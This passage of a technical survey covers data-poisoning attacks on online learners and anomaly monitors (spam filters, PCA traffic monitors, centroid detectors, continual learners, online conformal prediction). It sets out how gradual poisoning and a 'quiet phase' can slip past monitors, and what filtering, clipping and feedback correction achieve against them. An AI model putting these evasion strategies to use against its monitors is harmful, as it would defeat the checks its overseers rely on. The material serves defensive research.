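| One week, 10% more traffic | 24% | 76% |
| Three weeks, traffic growing by 5% a week | 50% | 50% |

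The one-week figures come from an attacker who can see the traffic at the compromised junction and adds more chaff when that traffic is already heavy. An attacker who switched a fixed amount on and off at random did less damage. Keeping more than four directions did not protect the monitor.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, developed a more robust version of the PCA monitor. Standard PCA measures variation by squared distances, which give a few extreme swings a very large influence. Antidote chooses its directions using a measure of spread that extreme values affect much less. Nelson compared the two monitors over a range of alarm thresholds and found that they performed about equally well on clean data. With 10% chaff, standard PCA's performance fell sharply, while Antidote's fell only slightly.

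The new monitor also needed a new alarm threshold. The usual formula had worked for standard PCA, but with the robust directions it would have set a threshold that flagged too much normal traffic. Both versions output only an alarm or no alarm, so there are no probabilities to check for calibration. The closest equivalent is whether a threshold produces the intended rate of false alarms, and repairing the model was enough to make the usual formula miss that rate.

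### How far a minority of the data can move a centre

Experiments like these show what particular attacks achieved, but a different attacker might do better. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved a limit on what an attacker can achieve against a very simple detector. The detector keeps a running average of past data points, called the centre, and raises an alarm when a new point lies farther from it than a fixed radius. Each time the detector accepts a point, the centre moves 1/n of the way towards that point, just as the lender's running average moved with each new label.

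The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point that currently lies outside the radius. The best strategy is to submit points just inside the boundary, in the direction of the malicious one. The detector accepts each of these points, and each moves the centre by 1/n of the radius, so the attacker can place the next one slightly farther out.

An attacker who supplies all the data can move the centre any distance this way. With n = 1,000, shifting it by three radii takes 3,000 points. A detector that weights its whole history equally is much harder to move, because each new point makes up a smaller share of the data. After 1,000 clean points, the same shift would take at least 19,000 attack points. But it also adapts more and more slowly to real changes in traffic.

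The picture changes if the attacker supplies only a share ν of the points. Let D be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. Attack points push it outwards by an average of ν/n per step, while legitimate points, which still cluster around the original centre, pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance when:

D = ν/(1 − ν)

However long the attack lasts, the expected shift never exceeds about 0.05 radii for an attacker with 5% of the data, 0.11 with 10%, and a full radius with 50%. With n = 1,000 and a 10% share, the centre moves half of its maximum distance in about 770 points, of which about 77 come from the attacker. After that, continuing the attack moves the centre less and less.

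The proof assumes that legitimate points come independently from a fixed distribution centred on the starting position, and that the attacker's share stays constant. It also assumes the detector keeps accepting all legitimate points after the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov drop this last assumption in a second version, where the operator resets the detector and pauses learning if its false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α. The bound becomes (ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α)), which is 0.058 radii for ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, only slightly higher than before.

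The assumption of a fixed distribution is harder to accept, since operators retrain detectors because normal traffic changes. If legitimate traffic drifted in the attacker's direction, the centre could move farther than the bound allows.

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on recorded web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers. The malicious requests lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so an attacker would need to control about 5.5% to 15% of the traffic to make the detector accept them. For one exploit, the formula gave a minimum share of 15.2%, and in simulation an attacker with 14% failed and one with 16% succeeded. A busy website might receive too much legitimate traffic for an attacker to reach such shares easily, but a quiet one has much less protection.

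Like the other studies, this one measured no probabilities, but it did compare an intended false-alarm rate with the actual one. The researchers set the radius to produce false alarms on 0.1% of legitimate requests, then tracked how far the rate rose under attack. They concluded that 0.5% was a sensible point to stop learning. An operator who wants to use this check needs some traffic known to be legitimate to tell which alarms are false.

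### Sudden and gradual attacks

A sudden attack works when the learner trains on incoming data without screening it. SpamBayes trained on whatever the user labelled, so 101 messages could ruin it in a single retraining. The centre-based detector ignores any point outside its radius, so the attacker has to work in small steps.

Gradual poisoning works because each retraining updates the baseline against which the model checks new data. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when traffic on a link is more than 10% above the previous week's level, and leaves that traffic out of its training data. A sudden jump of 30% sets off the alarm and is excluded from training, but growth of 5% a week never sets it off and takes traffic 34% above its starting level in six weeks. Nelson compared several growth rates for the chaff sent to the PCA monitor. Weekly increases of 5% and 15% raised the share of missed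 floods within a few weeks, while increases of 1% and 2% took many weeks but were harder to notice.

The same tactic defeats a calibration dashboard. In the lender example, sudden corruption set off an alarm at the start. If the corruption grows evenly to the same level over 2,300 labels, the model adapts almost as fast. The measured gap then averages no more than about 0.0035, far below the estimate's random variation of 0.02 to 0.03. By the end, the true gap is about 0.077, but the dashboard has shown no clear warning.

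Attackers do not always gain by poisoning a model slowly, though. The PCA monitor became easier to evade as the weeks passed, but the centre-based detector could be shifted only so far because legitimate data kept pulling it back. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) later studied poisoning of more complex models, autoencoders that keep learning while they monitor industrial control systems. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when it reproduces new ones badly. Their results suggest that these detectors resist poisoning better than models in fields such as image recognition.

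## Experiments on models that update as each example arrives

The spam filter and the PCA monitor in the previous section retrained from time to time on accumulated data. Many other models update after every example or small batch, so an attacker can watch each update and adapt. Between 2018 and 2023, several research groups simulated such attacks on models that are tiny by current standards, usually assuming that the attacker could see the model's weights and knew its update rule. Their results show what a very well-informed attacker could do, but none of the experiments involved a deployed system.

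### Harming the final model or every version of it

Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish attackers by their goals. A semi-online attacker cares only about the model that exists when the stream of examples ends, for instance because a company will then deploy it unchanged. A fully online attacker wants every version along the way to be bad, because the operator uses each one, as with a tool that keeps predicting share prices. The learner takes one gradient step per example, following the update rule described earlier. Let w_t be the model's weights after t examples, T the length of the stream, and f(w) the harm done by a model with weights w, such as its error rate. Then:

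- semi-online attacker: maximise f(w_T)
- fully online attacker: maximise f(w_1) + f(w_2) + … + f(w_T)

Both attackers can alter a limited number of examples, and both know the entire stream in advance, including its order. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) later made the fully online attacker more realistic in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*. This attacker sees only past examples and can add bad ones only at fixed points in the stream, such as when a compromised supplier delivers its data.

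The best time to alter labels depends on the attacker's goal. In a running average that gives each new label a weight of 0.01, the last of 400 labels makes up 1% of the final estimate, while the first makes up only 0.018% because 399 later labels have diluted it. A semi-online attacker, who targets only the final estimate, should therefore alter labels near the end. A fully online attacker, who targets every estimate, should start early, because the first label affects all 400 estimates and its shares in them add up to 0.98, compared with 0.01 for the last label.

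Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments showed much the same pattern. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs probabilities, on streams of 400 examples from four datasets: artificial points, handwritten digits, pictures of footwear, and spam. Without an attack, the classifier was more than 90% accurate. When the learning rate stayed constant or fell slowly, the semi-online attacker's most damaging changes clustered at the end of the stream, while the fully online attacker's were mostly towards the beginning. These attacks were highly effective on every dataset except the artificial points. They did more harm than attacks designed for a fixed dataset or flipping the same number of labels.

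When the learning rate fell quickly, in proportion to 1/t, the attacks became more effective, and both attackers did best by attacking at the start. The running average may again explain why. The table shows how much the first and last of 400 labels contribute to the final estimate.

| Weight given to label number t | Share of first label | Share of last label |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.01 | 0.018% | 1% |
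| 1/t | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 0.25/t | 6.1% | 0.06% |

The last row uses the learning rates from the digit experiment. At these rates, the model barely changes after the first few dozen examples, so whoever controls those examples has a lasting influence on it. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that a model is most vulnerable when it depends heavily on a few examples. They recommend averaging the weights of many recent versions of the model but did not test this.

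### Poisoning as a control problem

An attacker who cannot see the future has to decide what to do with each example as it arrives. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat this as a control problem, like steering a vehicle along a road that comes into view only gradually. It has four parts:

- **State:** the model's current weights and the example that has just arrived.
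- **Action:** the altered example that the attacker passes on to the model.
- **Cost:** the distance between the model and the attacker's target, multiplied by a chosen weight, plus the size of the alteration.
- **Unknowns:** the future examples and the distribution that produces them, which the attacker estimates from past examples.

The attacker tries to minimise the expected total cost over time, with later costs counting slightly less.

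Here is one step for a running average. A sensor always reads 20 °C, and its average is also 20 °C. The attacker wants the average to be 21 °C and gives this goal a weight of 10. Each reading moves the average by 1% of the difference between them. The cost of one step is:

10 × (new average − 21)² + (altered reading − 20)²

A greedy attacker, who considers only the current step, raises the reading by about 0.1 °C, which moves the average to 20.001 °C. Because only 1% of any change reaches the average, a larger change would add more to the attacker's cost than it removed. If the attacker continues this way, the average never exceeds 20.09 °C, and the cost per step falls only from 10 to about 8.3. An attacker who thinks further ahead will accept larger changes. Keeping the reading at 20.91 °C eventually brings the average to 20.91 °C as well, at a cost of only 0.91 per step (ignoring the discount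 on later costs).

Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference in a simulated clustering model that tracks the centres of two groups of points. The true centres were −1 and 1, and the attacker wanted the model to place them at −3 and 3. After 500 steps, the total cost was 3,643 without an attack and 3,372 with a greedy one. An attacker who planned 100 steps ahead and revised the plan after each step reduced it to 1,265. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the future would have reduced it only slightly further, to 1,256.

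In ten further tests on real datasets, greedy attacks again achieved little. Attacks that planned ahead made their largest changes early, to bring the model near the target, and then needed only small changes to keep it there. An operator who looks for unusual examples is therefore most likely to notice the attack at the beginning. The study reports how well the attacker did, but not the accuracy or calibration of the poisoned models.

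### Probabilities that go wrong before the answers do

In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) worked out how the damage grows with the strength of an attack. They call the source of correct labels the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The attacker blends each correct label with a false one, and C is the price of altering labels, so 1/C measures the strength of the attack. Let d be the student's distance from the correct model, where 0 means that it has learned the teacher's labels and 1 that it has learned the attacker's. For a linear model that trains on very large batches, the attacker's best long-run result is:

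d = 1/(C + 1)

This is the value of d that minimises (1 − d)² + C × d², where the first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises altering labels. The patient attacker in the sensor example solved the same problem. A weight of 10 on the goal corresponds to C = 0.1, which gives d = 0.91.

If the attacker wants every answer reversed, the student's output becomes (1 − 2d) times the correct output, which is a number between −1 and 1 whose sign is the answer. A stronger attack shrinks the student's output towards zero, but the sign stays the same until d passes 0.5, at C = 1. Accuracy, which Margiotta and colleagues measure as agreement with the teacher, therefore stays at 100% up to an attack strength of 1 and then drops to zero.

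The study did not examine calibration, but one can derive it if the outputs represent probabilities. Adding 1 to an output and halving the result converts it to a probability. If the correct probability is p, the student's output converts to d + (1 − 2d)p, which is the flip-rate formula with a = b = d.

| Attack strength (1/C) | d | Stated probability of a 90% event | Answers that match the teacher's |
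|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 83% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 74% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 63% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 52% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 0.52 | 48% | 0% |

By the time accuracy begins to change, the stated probabilities carry almost no information. An operator who monitored only accuracy would see a sudden failure, although calibration had been worsening since the attack strength rose above zero.

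Margiotta and colleagues also attacked four larger classifiers that sorted handwritten digits or pictures of cats and dogs. The accuracy of each collapsed once the attack passed a critical strength. Small batches helped the attacker, who could tailor the alteration to a few examples instead of choosing one that worked on average. For C = 1, the theory gives d = 0.75 with single examples and 0.5 with very large batches. Limited access weakened the attack. An attacker who could reach only a tenth of each large batch, and did not adjust for the clean examples, would get d = 0.09.

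Margiotta and colleagues found that a greedy attacker could do almost as well as one who knew the future. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but Margiotta and colleagues let their greedy attacker put extra weight on the harm at the next step, to stand in for the harm that would follow. In the sensor example, each reading influences the average for roughly 100 steps. If the greedy attacker multiplies the weight on the goal by 100, the average settles at 20.91 °C, as it does for the patient attacker. So a successful attack may need very little computation.

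### A quiet phase before the damage

The attacks described so far do their damage gradually, so an operator may notice falling accuracy in time to stop training. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that first makes the model more vulnerable to a later batch while keeping its accuracy within a normal range. That single batch then causes most of the damage.

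A small update on one batch changes the model's error on other data by approximately:

change in error = −learning rate × overlap of the two gradients

The overlap is positive if training on either set of data would change the weights in similar ways. It is normally positive, which is why learning from one batch improves predictions on others. During the quiet phase, altered examples push the model towards weights where the overlap with a particular later batch is negative. Learning from that batch then makes the model worse, even if the batch is clean.

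The researchers tested this in two simulations on a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories. In one, the attacker altered the photographs in the data stream. The other imitated federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send a central server only their proposed weight changes. There, the attacker could alter those changes directly. The table gives accuracy before and after a single update.

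| Simulation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs: clean batch, no quiet phase | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| Photographs: altered batch, no quiet phase | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| Photographs: quiet phase, then clean batch | 80.9% | 76.9% |
| Photographs: quiet phase, then altered batch | 81.2% | 70.1% |
| Federated: quiet phase, then clean batch | 82.1% | 27.7% |

The collapse to 27.7% is the paper's headline result, but it applies to an attacker who can tamper with the proposed weight changes. The fourth row, where accuracy fell by 11 points, is closer to what someone who controls only a data feed could do. Also raising the learner's momentum, a training setting that controls how strongly past updates carry over into new ones, increased the drop to 12 points, but a data supplier could not normally change that setting.

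The quiet phase still lowered accuracy by two or three points. The researchers ended it early if accuracy fell below a set level, such as 80%. They did not monitor the model's confidence, so it is unknown whether calibration was already changing before the final batch.

### What filtering and clipping achieved

An operator can try to reject bad examples before the model learns from them. Wang and colleagues compared three filters on two-class problems. One rejects any example whose inputs are too large overall. Another rejects examples too far from the centre of their labelled class. The third, called Slab, also measures distance from that centre, but only along the line joining the two class centres.

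The size limit was the weakest defense. Wang and colleagues proved that a simple attack can always bring the model close to the attacker's target despite the limit, and that the number of bad examples needed grows only slowly with the precision the attacker wants. Slab, the strongest defense, could block attacks completely while accepting 70% to 80% of clean examples. In tests where a tenth of the stream was poisoned, the best settings usually kept 70% or 90% of the clean data. Stricter settings removed so many clean examples that the model learned too slowly.

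The difficulty of the task also mattered. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two invented problems. In both, the attacker adds one bad example for every ten clean ones, and the learner's only defence is a size limit. If a single number determines the right answer, the model can learn everything it needs from any clean example, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of clean examples. If the answer depends on 10,000 separate features and each clean example reveals only one, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million. In the experiments, models recovered quickly from poisoning on a tumour dataset with nine features, but on film reviews described by 100 features they made more errors than there were bad examples.

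All this assumes that the operator has clean data to calculate the class centres from. If the attacker was active from the beginning, or if normal data have changed since, the filter will measure distance from the wrong centres.

Clipping accepts every example but limits how far an update can move the model. In the federated simulation, Pang and colleagues found that accuracy after the quiet phase and one clean batch was 28% with a limit of 10, 70% with a limit of 1 and 81% with a limit of 0.1. But tight clipping also slowed ordinary learning. Clipping worked better against a single large poisoned update than against the quiet phase, which relied on smaller ones. Four anomaly detection methods also scored the altered photographs from the quiet phase as less anomalous than those from a conventional attack.

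Neither study measured calibration. However, both kinds of defence can distort a model's probabilities even when nobody is attacking, because a true outcome that the model had given a low probability looks much like a poisoned label. If a filter rejects half of the defaults in a low-risk group because defaulters usually look riskier, the model underestimates that group's risk, just as it would if the credit bureau had never received those records.

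Clipping can have a similar effect. In logistic regression, each example pulls on the estimate in proportion to the gap between its label and the stated probability. At a stated risk of 10%, a default pulls the estimate up by 0.9 and a repayment pulls it down by 0.1, so the pulls balance when there is one default for every nine repayments. If the operator limits each pull to 0.5, they balance at a stated risk s where 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.9 × s, or about 5.6%. The distortion is smaller if the operator clips each batch's combined pull instead, because opposite pulls partly cancel before the limit applies.

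### When learning still converges

More recent work covers continual learning, in which a model trains on a sequence of datasets, called tasks, and must learn each one without forgetting the earlier ones. Experiments up to 2025 showed that poisoned tasks can make such a model forget what it has learned, or can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it misclassify particular inputs. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) examines under what conditions the model will still approach the right answer, despite the poisoning, as the number of tasks grows.

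One study classifies attacks along three dimensions, for learners that fit each new task with a penalty for moving away from their previous weights. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed number. It is unbounded if the attacker's budget for each poisoned task grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks, and bounded if it grows more slowly. A shifted attack changes the average of the data, while a non-shifted one only adds noise that averages to zero.

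| Frequency | Size | Type | Does learning converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, with a suitable defence |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes |

"No guarantee" means that in some cases no learner of this type will converge, whatever penalty the operator chooses.

A plain average of all past data helps explain the table. If one task in ten reports a value that is 0.2 too high, the average stays 0.02 too high forever. If only ten tasks are ever bad, the error is 0.02 after 100 tasks but 0.0002 after 10,000. Bounded noise that averages to zero also fades. A persistent shift is the hardest to handle because, as Hu and Duan point out, it can be statistically indistinguishable from a genuine change in the data. The same ambiguity arose in the lender example, where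 a lower label frequency could mean falling risk or missing records.

Hu and Duan's defence against infrequent attacks calculates a score from the model's last two updates, after removing the influence of everything before them. Without that correction, a large update could mean either that the newest task is poisoned or that a clean task is correcting a poisoned model. If the score is unusually high, the operator discards both updates, since either task could be the poisoned one. With K poisoned tasks out of T, the remaining error is at most proportional to K²/T. For a single poisoned task, this bound shrinks as 1/T. If a tenth of all tasks are poisoned, K²/T equals T/100, which grows with T, so the bound no longer helps. The operator would also discard much of the data.

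The proof applies to linear regression where the labels are poisoned and the true relation is the same in every task. Hu and Duan also tested the defence on two image classifiers, each with 100 tasks, ten of them poisoned. The defence detected every attack. On one of the two datasets, an undefended model's accuracy was "deceptively stable" throughout, although it improved more slowly than without an attack.

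A method that stores some old examples and mixes them with each new task outperformed a standard penalty-based learner when attacks were rare, because the old examples were clean and kept the model from drifting too far. It performed significantly worse under frequent noise.

### How much a model should remember

Hu and Duan's guarantees rely on old evidence becoming ever harder to outweigh. This helps if the truth never changes, but most operators use online learners because they expect it to change. The learning rate determines how quickly new data replace old, and so how quickly the model absorbs both real changes and false ones. The table shows this for a running average. The last column gives the standard deviation of the random jitter when 90% of labels are events.

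| Weight of each new label | Labels needed to absorb 90% of a real change | Share of an error absorbed from 50 bad labels in a row | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 99% | 0.069 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 39% | 0.021 |
| 0.001 | 2,300 | 5% | 0.007 |

A low learning rate protects against short bursts of bad labels but not long campaigns. After several thousand bad labels, all three models have learned most of the error, and the one with the lowest rate takes longest to unlearn it. In experiments on filters, Wang and colleagues also found that attacks that had failed at a lower learning rate succeeded at a higher one with the same number of bad examples.

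With a weight of 0.001, a single bad label causes an error a hundredth of the size it would be with a weight of 0.1, but the error lasts about a hundred times as long. Added up over all later estimates, the two errors come to the same total. The Brier score, however, penalises squared errors, so one large error counts for more than many small ones. On that measure, the total damage from the bad label is about 100 times greater with the weight of 0.1.

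So no single rate is safest against every attacker. An operator can run a model that updates quickly alongside one that updates slowly, and investigate when they disagree. A disagreement shows that the labels have changed recently, but not whether the change is real or the result of corrupted labels.

### What accuracy and loss imply about calibration

These studies report accuracy, the attacker's cost or the distance between two sets of weights. None reports calibration, and readers can infer it only in some cases.

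If a two-class model's accuracy is below 50%, it is miscalibrated. The model picks the class with the higher probability, so its confidence is always at least 50%. If it is right only 30% of the time, its expected calibration error (ECE) for confidence must be at least 0.20, the minimum gap between its average confidence and its accuracy. Where Margiotta and colleagues' theory predicts an accuracy of zero, a model that outputs probabilities would have an ECE of at least 0.5.

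With ten classes, a model's confidence can be as low as 10%, so low accuracy alone is much weaker evidence of poor calibration. After Pang and colleagues' attack, the federated model's accuracy was 27.7%. If its average confidence was still 80%, its ECE was at least 0.52. If its confidence had also dropped to about 28%, the model could have been inaccurate but well calibrated. The study does not report average confidence, so the model's calibration after the attack is unknown.

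A low loss is more informative about calibration than high accuracy. The ECE for the probability of a yes-or-no event cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score, so a Brier score of 0.01 on correct labels guarantees an ECE of at most 0.1. But many real outcomes are hard to predict, and their Brier scores are much higher. The perfectly calibrated lender model had a Brier score of 0.09, which guarantees only an ECE of at most 0.3.

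If a model can represent the true probabilities and its weights converge to the correct values, its predicted probabilities also become correct, and therefore calibrated. Hu and Duan's proofs do not establish this for classifiers because they concern regression, which predicts quantities instead of probabilities. They also provide little information about how wrong the model is before it converges, while the operator is using it.

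## Prediction sets adjusted by reported misses

Unlike the studies in the previous section, research on prediction sets measures something close to calibration. A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Its coverage is the share of cases in which it does. Online conformal prediction keeps coverage on target by making the lists longer after a miss and shorter after a hit. The method works on any data, even data an adversary chooses, but only with accurate reports of which sets missed.

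### How the threshold moves

Suppose an app identifies animals in photographs. Each round has five steps.

1. The model gives every possible answer a probability, say 70% for a fox, 20% for a dog, 8% for a wolf and 2% for a cat.
2. The app turns each probability into a score for how badly that answer fits. A common choice is 1 minus the probability, which gives 0.30, 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98.
3. The prediction set contains every answer with a score no higher than the current threshold, r. If r is 0.85, the set is "fox or dog".
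4. Someone reports whether the right answer was in the set. The report e is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit.
5. The app adjusts the threshold:

r(t+1) = r(t) − η(α − e(t))

Here α is the target miss rate and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, and the threshold holds steady only if one report in ten is a miss.

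When the model predicts a quantity, the score can be the distance between the prediction and the outcome, so the prediction set is an interval. A forecast of 18.8 °C with a threshold of 2.5 °C gives an interval from 16.3 °C to 21.3 °C. The suspect Paris reading of 21.9 °C would have counted as a miss, even if the actual air temperature stayed within that interval.

Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the method in a slightly different form in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They adjust the miss rate used to choose a threshold from past scores, rather than the threshold itself. They tested it on the daily volatility of share prices and showed results for four stocks on which a version with a fixed miss rate had clearly failed. The adaptive version kept its coverage near 90% on all four, including the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. *When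 World Models Lie* (2026) uses the method for safety analysis.

### Why hostile data cannot push coverage off target

Adding up the updates over T rounds gives:

reported miss rate − α = (r(T+1) − r(1)) / (ηT)

So the miss rate can stay away from its target only if the threshold keeps moving in one direction. With correct reports, it can't. Let B be the highest possible score, which is 1 in the animal app. Once the threshold reaches B, the set contains every answer, so a miss is impossible and the threshold must fall. Once it drops below 0, the set is empty, every round is a miss and the threshold must rise. The gap between the miss rate and the target is therefore at most:

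(B + η) / (ηT)

With B = 1 and η = 0.05, the limit is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 0.21 after 10,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses every photograph and every animal, or has poisoned the model itself, although a bad model makes the lists longer.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average. The app could include the right answer for every clear photograph and miss it for most of the blurred ones. It could even list every animal in nine rounds out of ten and none in the tenth. A small step size also makes the guarantee slow to take effect. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005, for which their guarantee still allows average coverage to be up to 18 percentage points off target after 1,000 rounds, although coverage in their tests was much closer than that.

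### What false reports do to coverage

The proof breaks down if someone can report a miss when the set contains every answer. Suppose each report has a probability p of being wrong, in either direction, and let m be the true miss rate. The flip-rate formula gives the reported miss rate as p + (1 − 2p)m. The threshold stops drifting when this equals α, so the true miss rate settles at:

m = (α − p) / (1 − 2p)

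With a 10% target and 5% random flips, the real miss rate m is (0.10 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.10), or 5.6%. The flips go in both directions, but hits far outnumber misses, so the flips add more misses than they hide. If 1,000 rounds contain 100 real misses, 5% flips turn 45 hits into reported misses and hide only five real ones. The app responds to the 40 extra reported misses by making its lists longer than they need to be.

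More generally, if a is the share of misses recorded as hits and b the share of hits recorded as misses, the true miss rate settles at (α − b)/(1 − a − b), as long as that value is between 0 and 1. The table shows this rate for a 10% target.

| False reports | True miss rate | Reported miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 5% of all reports flipped | 5.6% | 10% |
| 8% of all reports flipped | 2.4% | 10% |
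| 10% of all reports flipped | 0% | 10% |
| 15% of all reports flipped | 0% | 15% |
| Half of all misses hidden | 20% | 10% |
| 80% of all misses hidden | 50% | 10% |
| 45% of misses hidden, 5% of hits reported as misses | 10% | 10% |

The reported miss rate is almost always 10% because the method adjusts the prediction sets to keep it there. An operator who watches only that number learns very little about true coverage.

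At 10% flips, false misses alone meet the target, so the threshold climbs until every answer is included. Above 10%, it keeps climbing past the highest score, which delays recovery. With 15% flips and a step of 0.05, the threshold rises by an average of 0.0025 per round, or about 25 over 10,000 rounds. Once the reports are correct again, it falls by only 0.005 per round, so the app would keep listing every animal for about another 5,000 rounds.

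Hidden misses are more dangerous because they make the lists too short. If half of all real misses go unreported, the true miss rate settles at 20% while the monitor shows 10%. This can happen without an attacker if an app counts every miss that a user doesn't report as a hit.

### A limit for any pattern of false reports

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, let the reports be flipped in any pattern at all. Let F be the number of hits reported as misses, and H the number of misses reported as hits. Their first theorem limits the gap between the true miss rate and the target:

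gap ≤ (B + η)/(ηT) + |F − H|/T + max(αH, (1 − α)F)/T

The first term is the bound for correct reports, and it shrinks to zero over time. The second is the imbalance between the two kinds of error, which is zero when they are equally numerous, as in the last row of the table. The third allows for drift, because false reports can push the threshold outside the range of possible scores, where correct reports would have moved it back.

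In the example with 5% flips, 10,000 rounds would contain about 472 false misses and 28 hidden ones. With B = 1 and η = 0.05, the three terms are roughly 0.2, 4.4 and 4.2 percentage points, for a total of 8.9. The real gap is half that, at 4.4 points, and nearly all of it comes from the imbalance between false and hidden misses. For random flips, Wang and colleagues simplify the limit to about 2p in the long run. At p = 5%, that is 10 points, which doesn't rule out even a true miss rate of zero.

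Once the threshold has settled, an attacker needs a net of one false report per 100 rounds to move the true miss rate by one percentage point. To double the rate from 10% to 20% over 10,000 rounds, the attacker must hide 1,000 misses. Someone who controls only a few reports can't change average coverage much, but could do serious harm if those reports all concern the same kind of case.

Wang and colleagues tested random flips on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They used 10,000 photographs, set a coverage target of 90%, repeated the experiment 10,000 times and measured true coverage against the correct labels. The standard method's coverage rose and settled close to 100%, and its sets grew until they contained nearly all the categories. As the formula predicts, higher flip rates made both effects worse.

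### Wrong labels instead of wrong reports

In many systems, the operator gets no direct reports of hits and misses and instead checks whether the prediction set contains the label, which may be wrong. Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, simulated such errors by replacing some labels with random categories. The table gives their CIFAR-100 results for a 90% target and a constant step size, averaged over four ways of scoring answers.

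| Labels replaced | Coverage gap | Average set size | Set size after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 points | 11.9 | 7.8 |
| 10% | 7.1 points | 21.8 | 8.8 |
| 15% | 8.0 points | 37.0 | 9.4 |

Random label errors do less damage than flipped reports because larger sets are more likely to contain the wrong label. If a set contains a third of all categories, a random wrong label has a one-in-three chance of being in it, in which case it causes no false miss. With 15% of labels replaced, false misses fall to 10% of reports at that size (0.15 × 2/3 = 0.10), so the sets stop growing. The measured average set size was 37 out of 100 categories, and 318 out of 1,000 on ImageNet. If 15% of reports were flipped instead, the sets would grow until they contained every category.

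The correction subtracts the expected number of false misses before each update. It reduced the coverage gap to about half a point or less. However, it assumes that the operator knows the error rate or can estimate it from past data. It also assumes that wrong labels are spread evenly over all categories, which is unlikely when an attacker chooses them.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary label errors need correcting. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) argue that sets calibrated on noisy labels still cover the true answer, and so need no correction, unless the errors are adversarial or otherwise pathological. That conclusion is fair for an operator whose errors are random and who only needs coverage of at least 90%. But a set of 37 categories is much less useful than a set of nine, and hidden misses push coverage below 90% whether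 or not they are deliberate.

### Rejecting impossible reports and correcting the rest

Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, filtering, overrides reports that can't be true. If the set contains every answer, a reported miss must be false, so the operator lowers the threshold instead of raising it. If the set is empty, a reported hit must be false, so the operator raises the threshold. Filtering removes the drift term from the theorem, and only false reports made while the threshold is within the normal range count towards the imbalance.

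Filtering helped on CIFAR-100, but coverage remained too high. At 5% flips, the threshold rarely leaves the normal range, so there is little to filter. At 15% flips, the threshold would stay in that range for at most two-thirds of the rounds, because false misses would otherwise exceed 10% of the updates. The app would still list every answer in at least a third of the rounds, although it would recover from the attack almost immediately.

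The second remedy, compensation, adds an estimate of how often the reports are wrong. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the operator spends the first 50 rounds on probes, of which 45 are full sets and five are empty ones. The operator knows the correct report for each probe, so every false one is obvious. The mix also keeps the miss rate during the probes at 10%. After that, the operator replaces each report within the normal range with:

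corrected report = (report − p) / (1 − 2p)

With p = 5%, a reported miss counts as 1.06 and a reported hit as −0.06. On average, these corrected values equal the true miss rate. When the true rate is 10%, the raw reports settle at 14% misses (0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10), so an operator whose dashboard showed the raw reports might think the repair had failed.

Compensation kept average coverage close to 90% at every flip rate tested, with much smaller sets than the other methods. It did almost as well as a version given the true flip rate. These are averages over many runs, but a real deployment gets only one set of probes. With a flip rate of 5%, the chance that all 50 reports are correct is about 8%. The operator would then underestimate the flip rate, and the true miss rate would settle at 6.4%. With five false reports, it would settle at 15.1%, and the chance of five or more is about 10%. More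 probes would reduce this error, but users would receive more useless lists. High flip rates also make the threshold less stable. At 40%, a reported miss counts as 3 and a reported hit as −2.

A more serious problem is that the correction assumes hits and misses are equally likely to be misreported. Suppose half of all misses are hidden and every hit is reported correctly. Two or three of the five empty sets then produce false reports, and none of the 45 full sets do. The operator concludes that about 6% of hits and 6% of misses are misreported, and so discounts reported misses that are genuine. The true miss rate settles close to 30%, compared with 20% without the correction. Estimating a and b separately from the two kinds of probe would fix this, but five empty sets are far too few to estimate a reliably.

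When flips come in long runs, as from a stuck sensor, Wang and colleagues send a probe at regular intervals and assume that its result holds until the next one. They tested this on a model that predicts how people rate the beauty of photographs. Over time, half of the reports were false, but true and false reports came in runs averaging about 200 rounds. Frequent probes kept coverage near 90%, even though independent flips at the same rate would have made the reports uninformative. With longer gaps between probes, coverage rose above the target.

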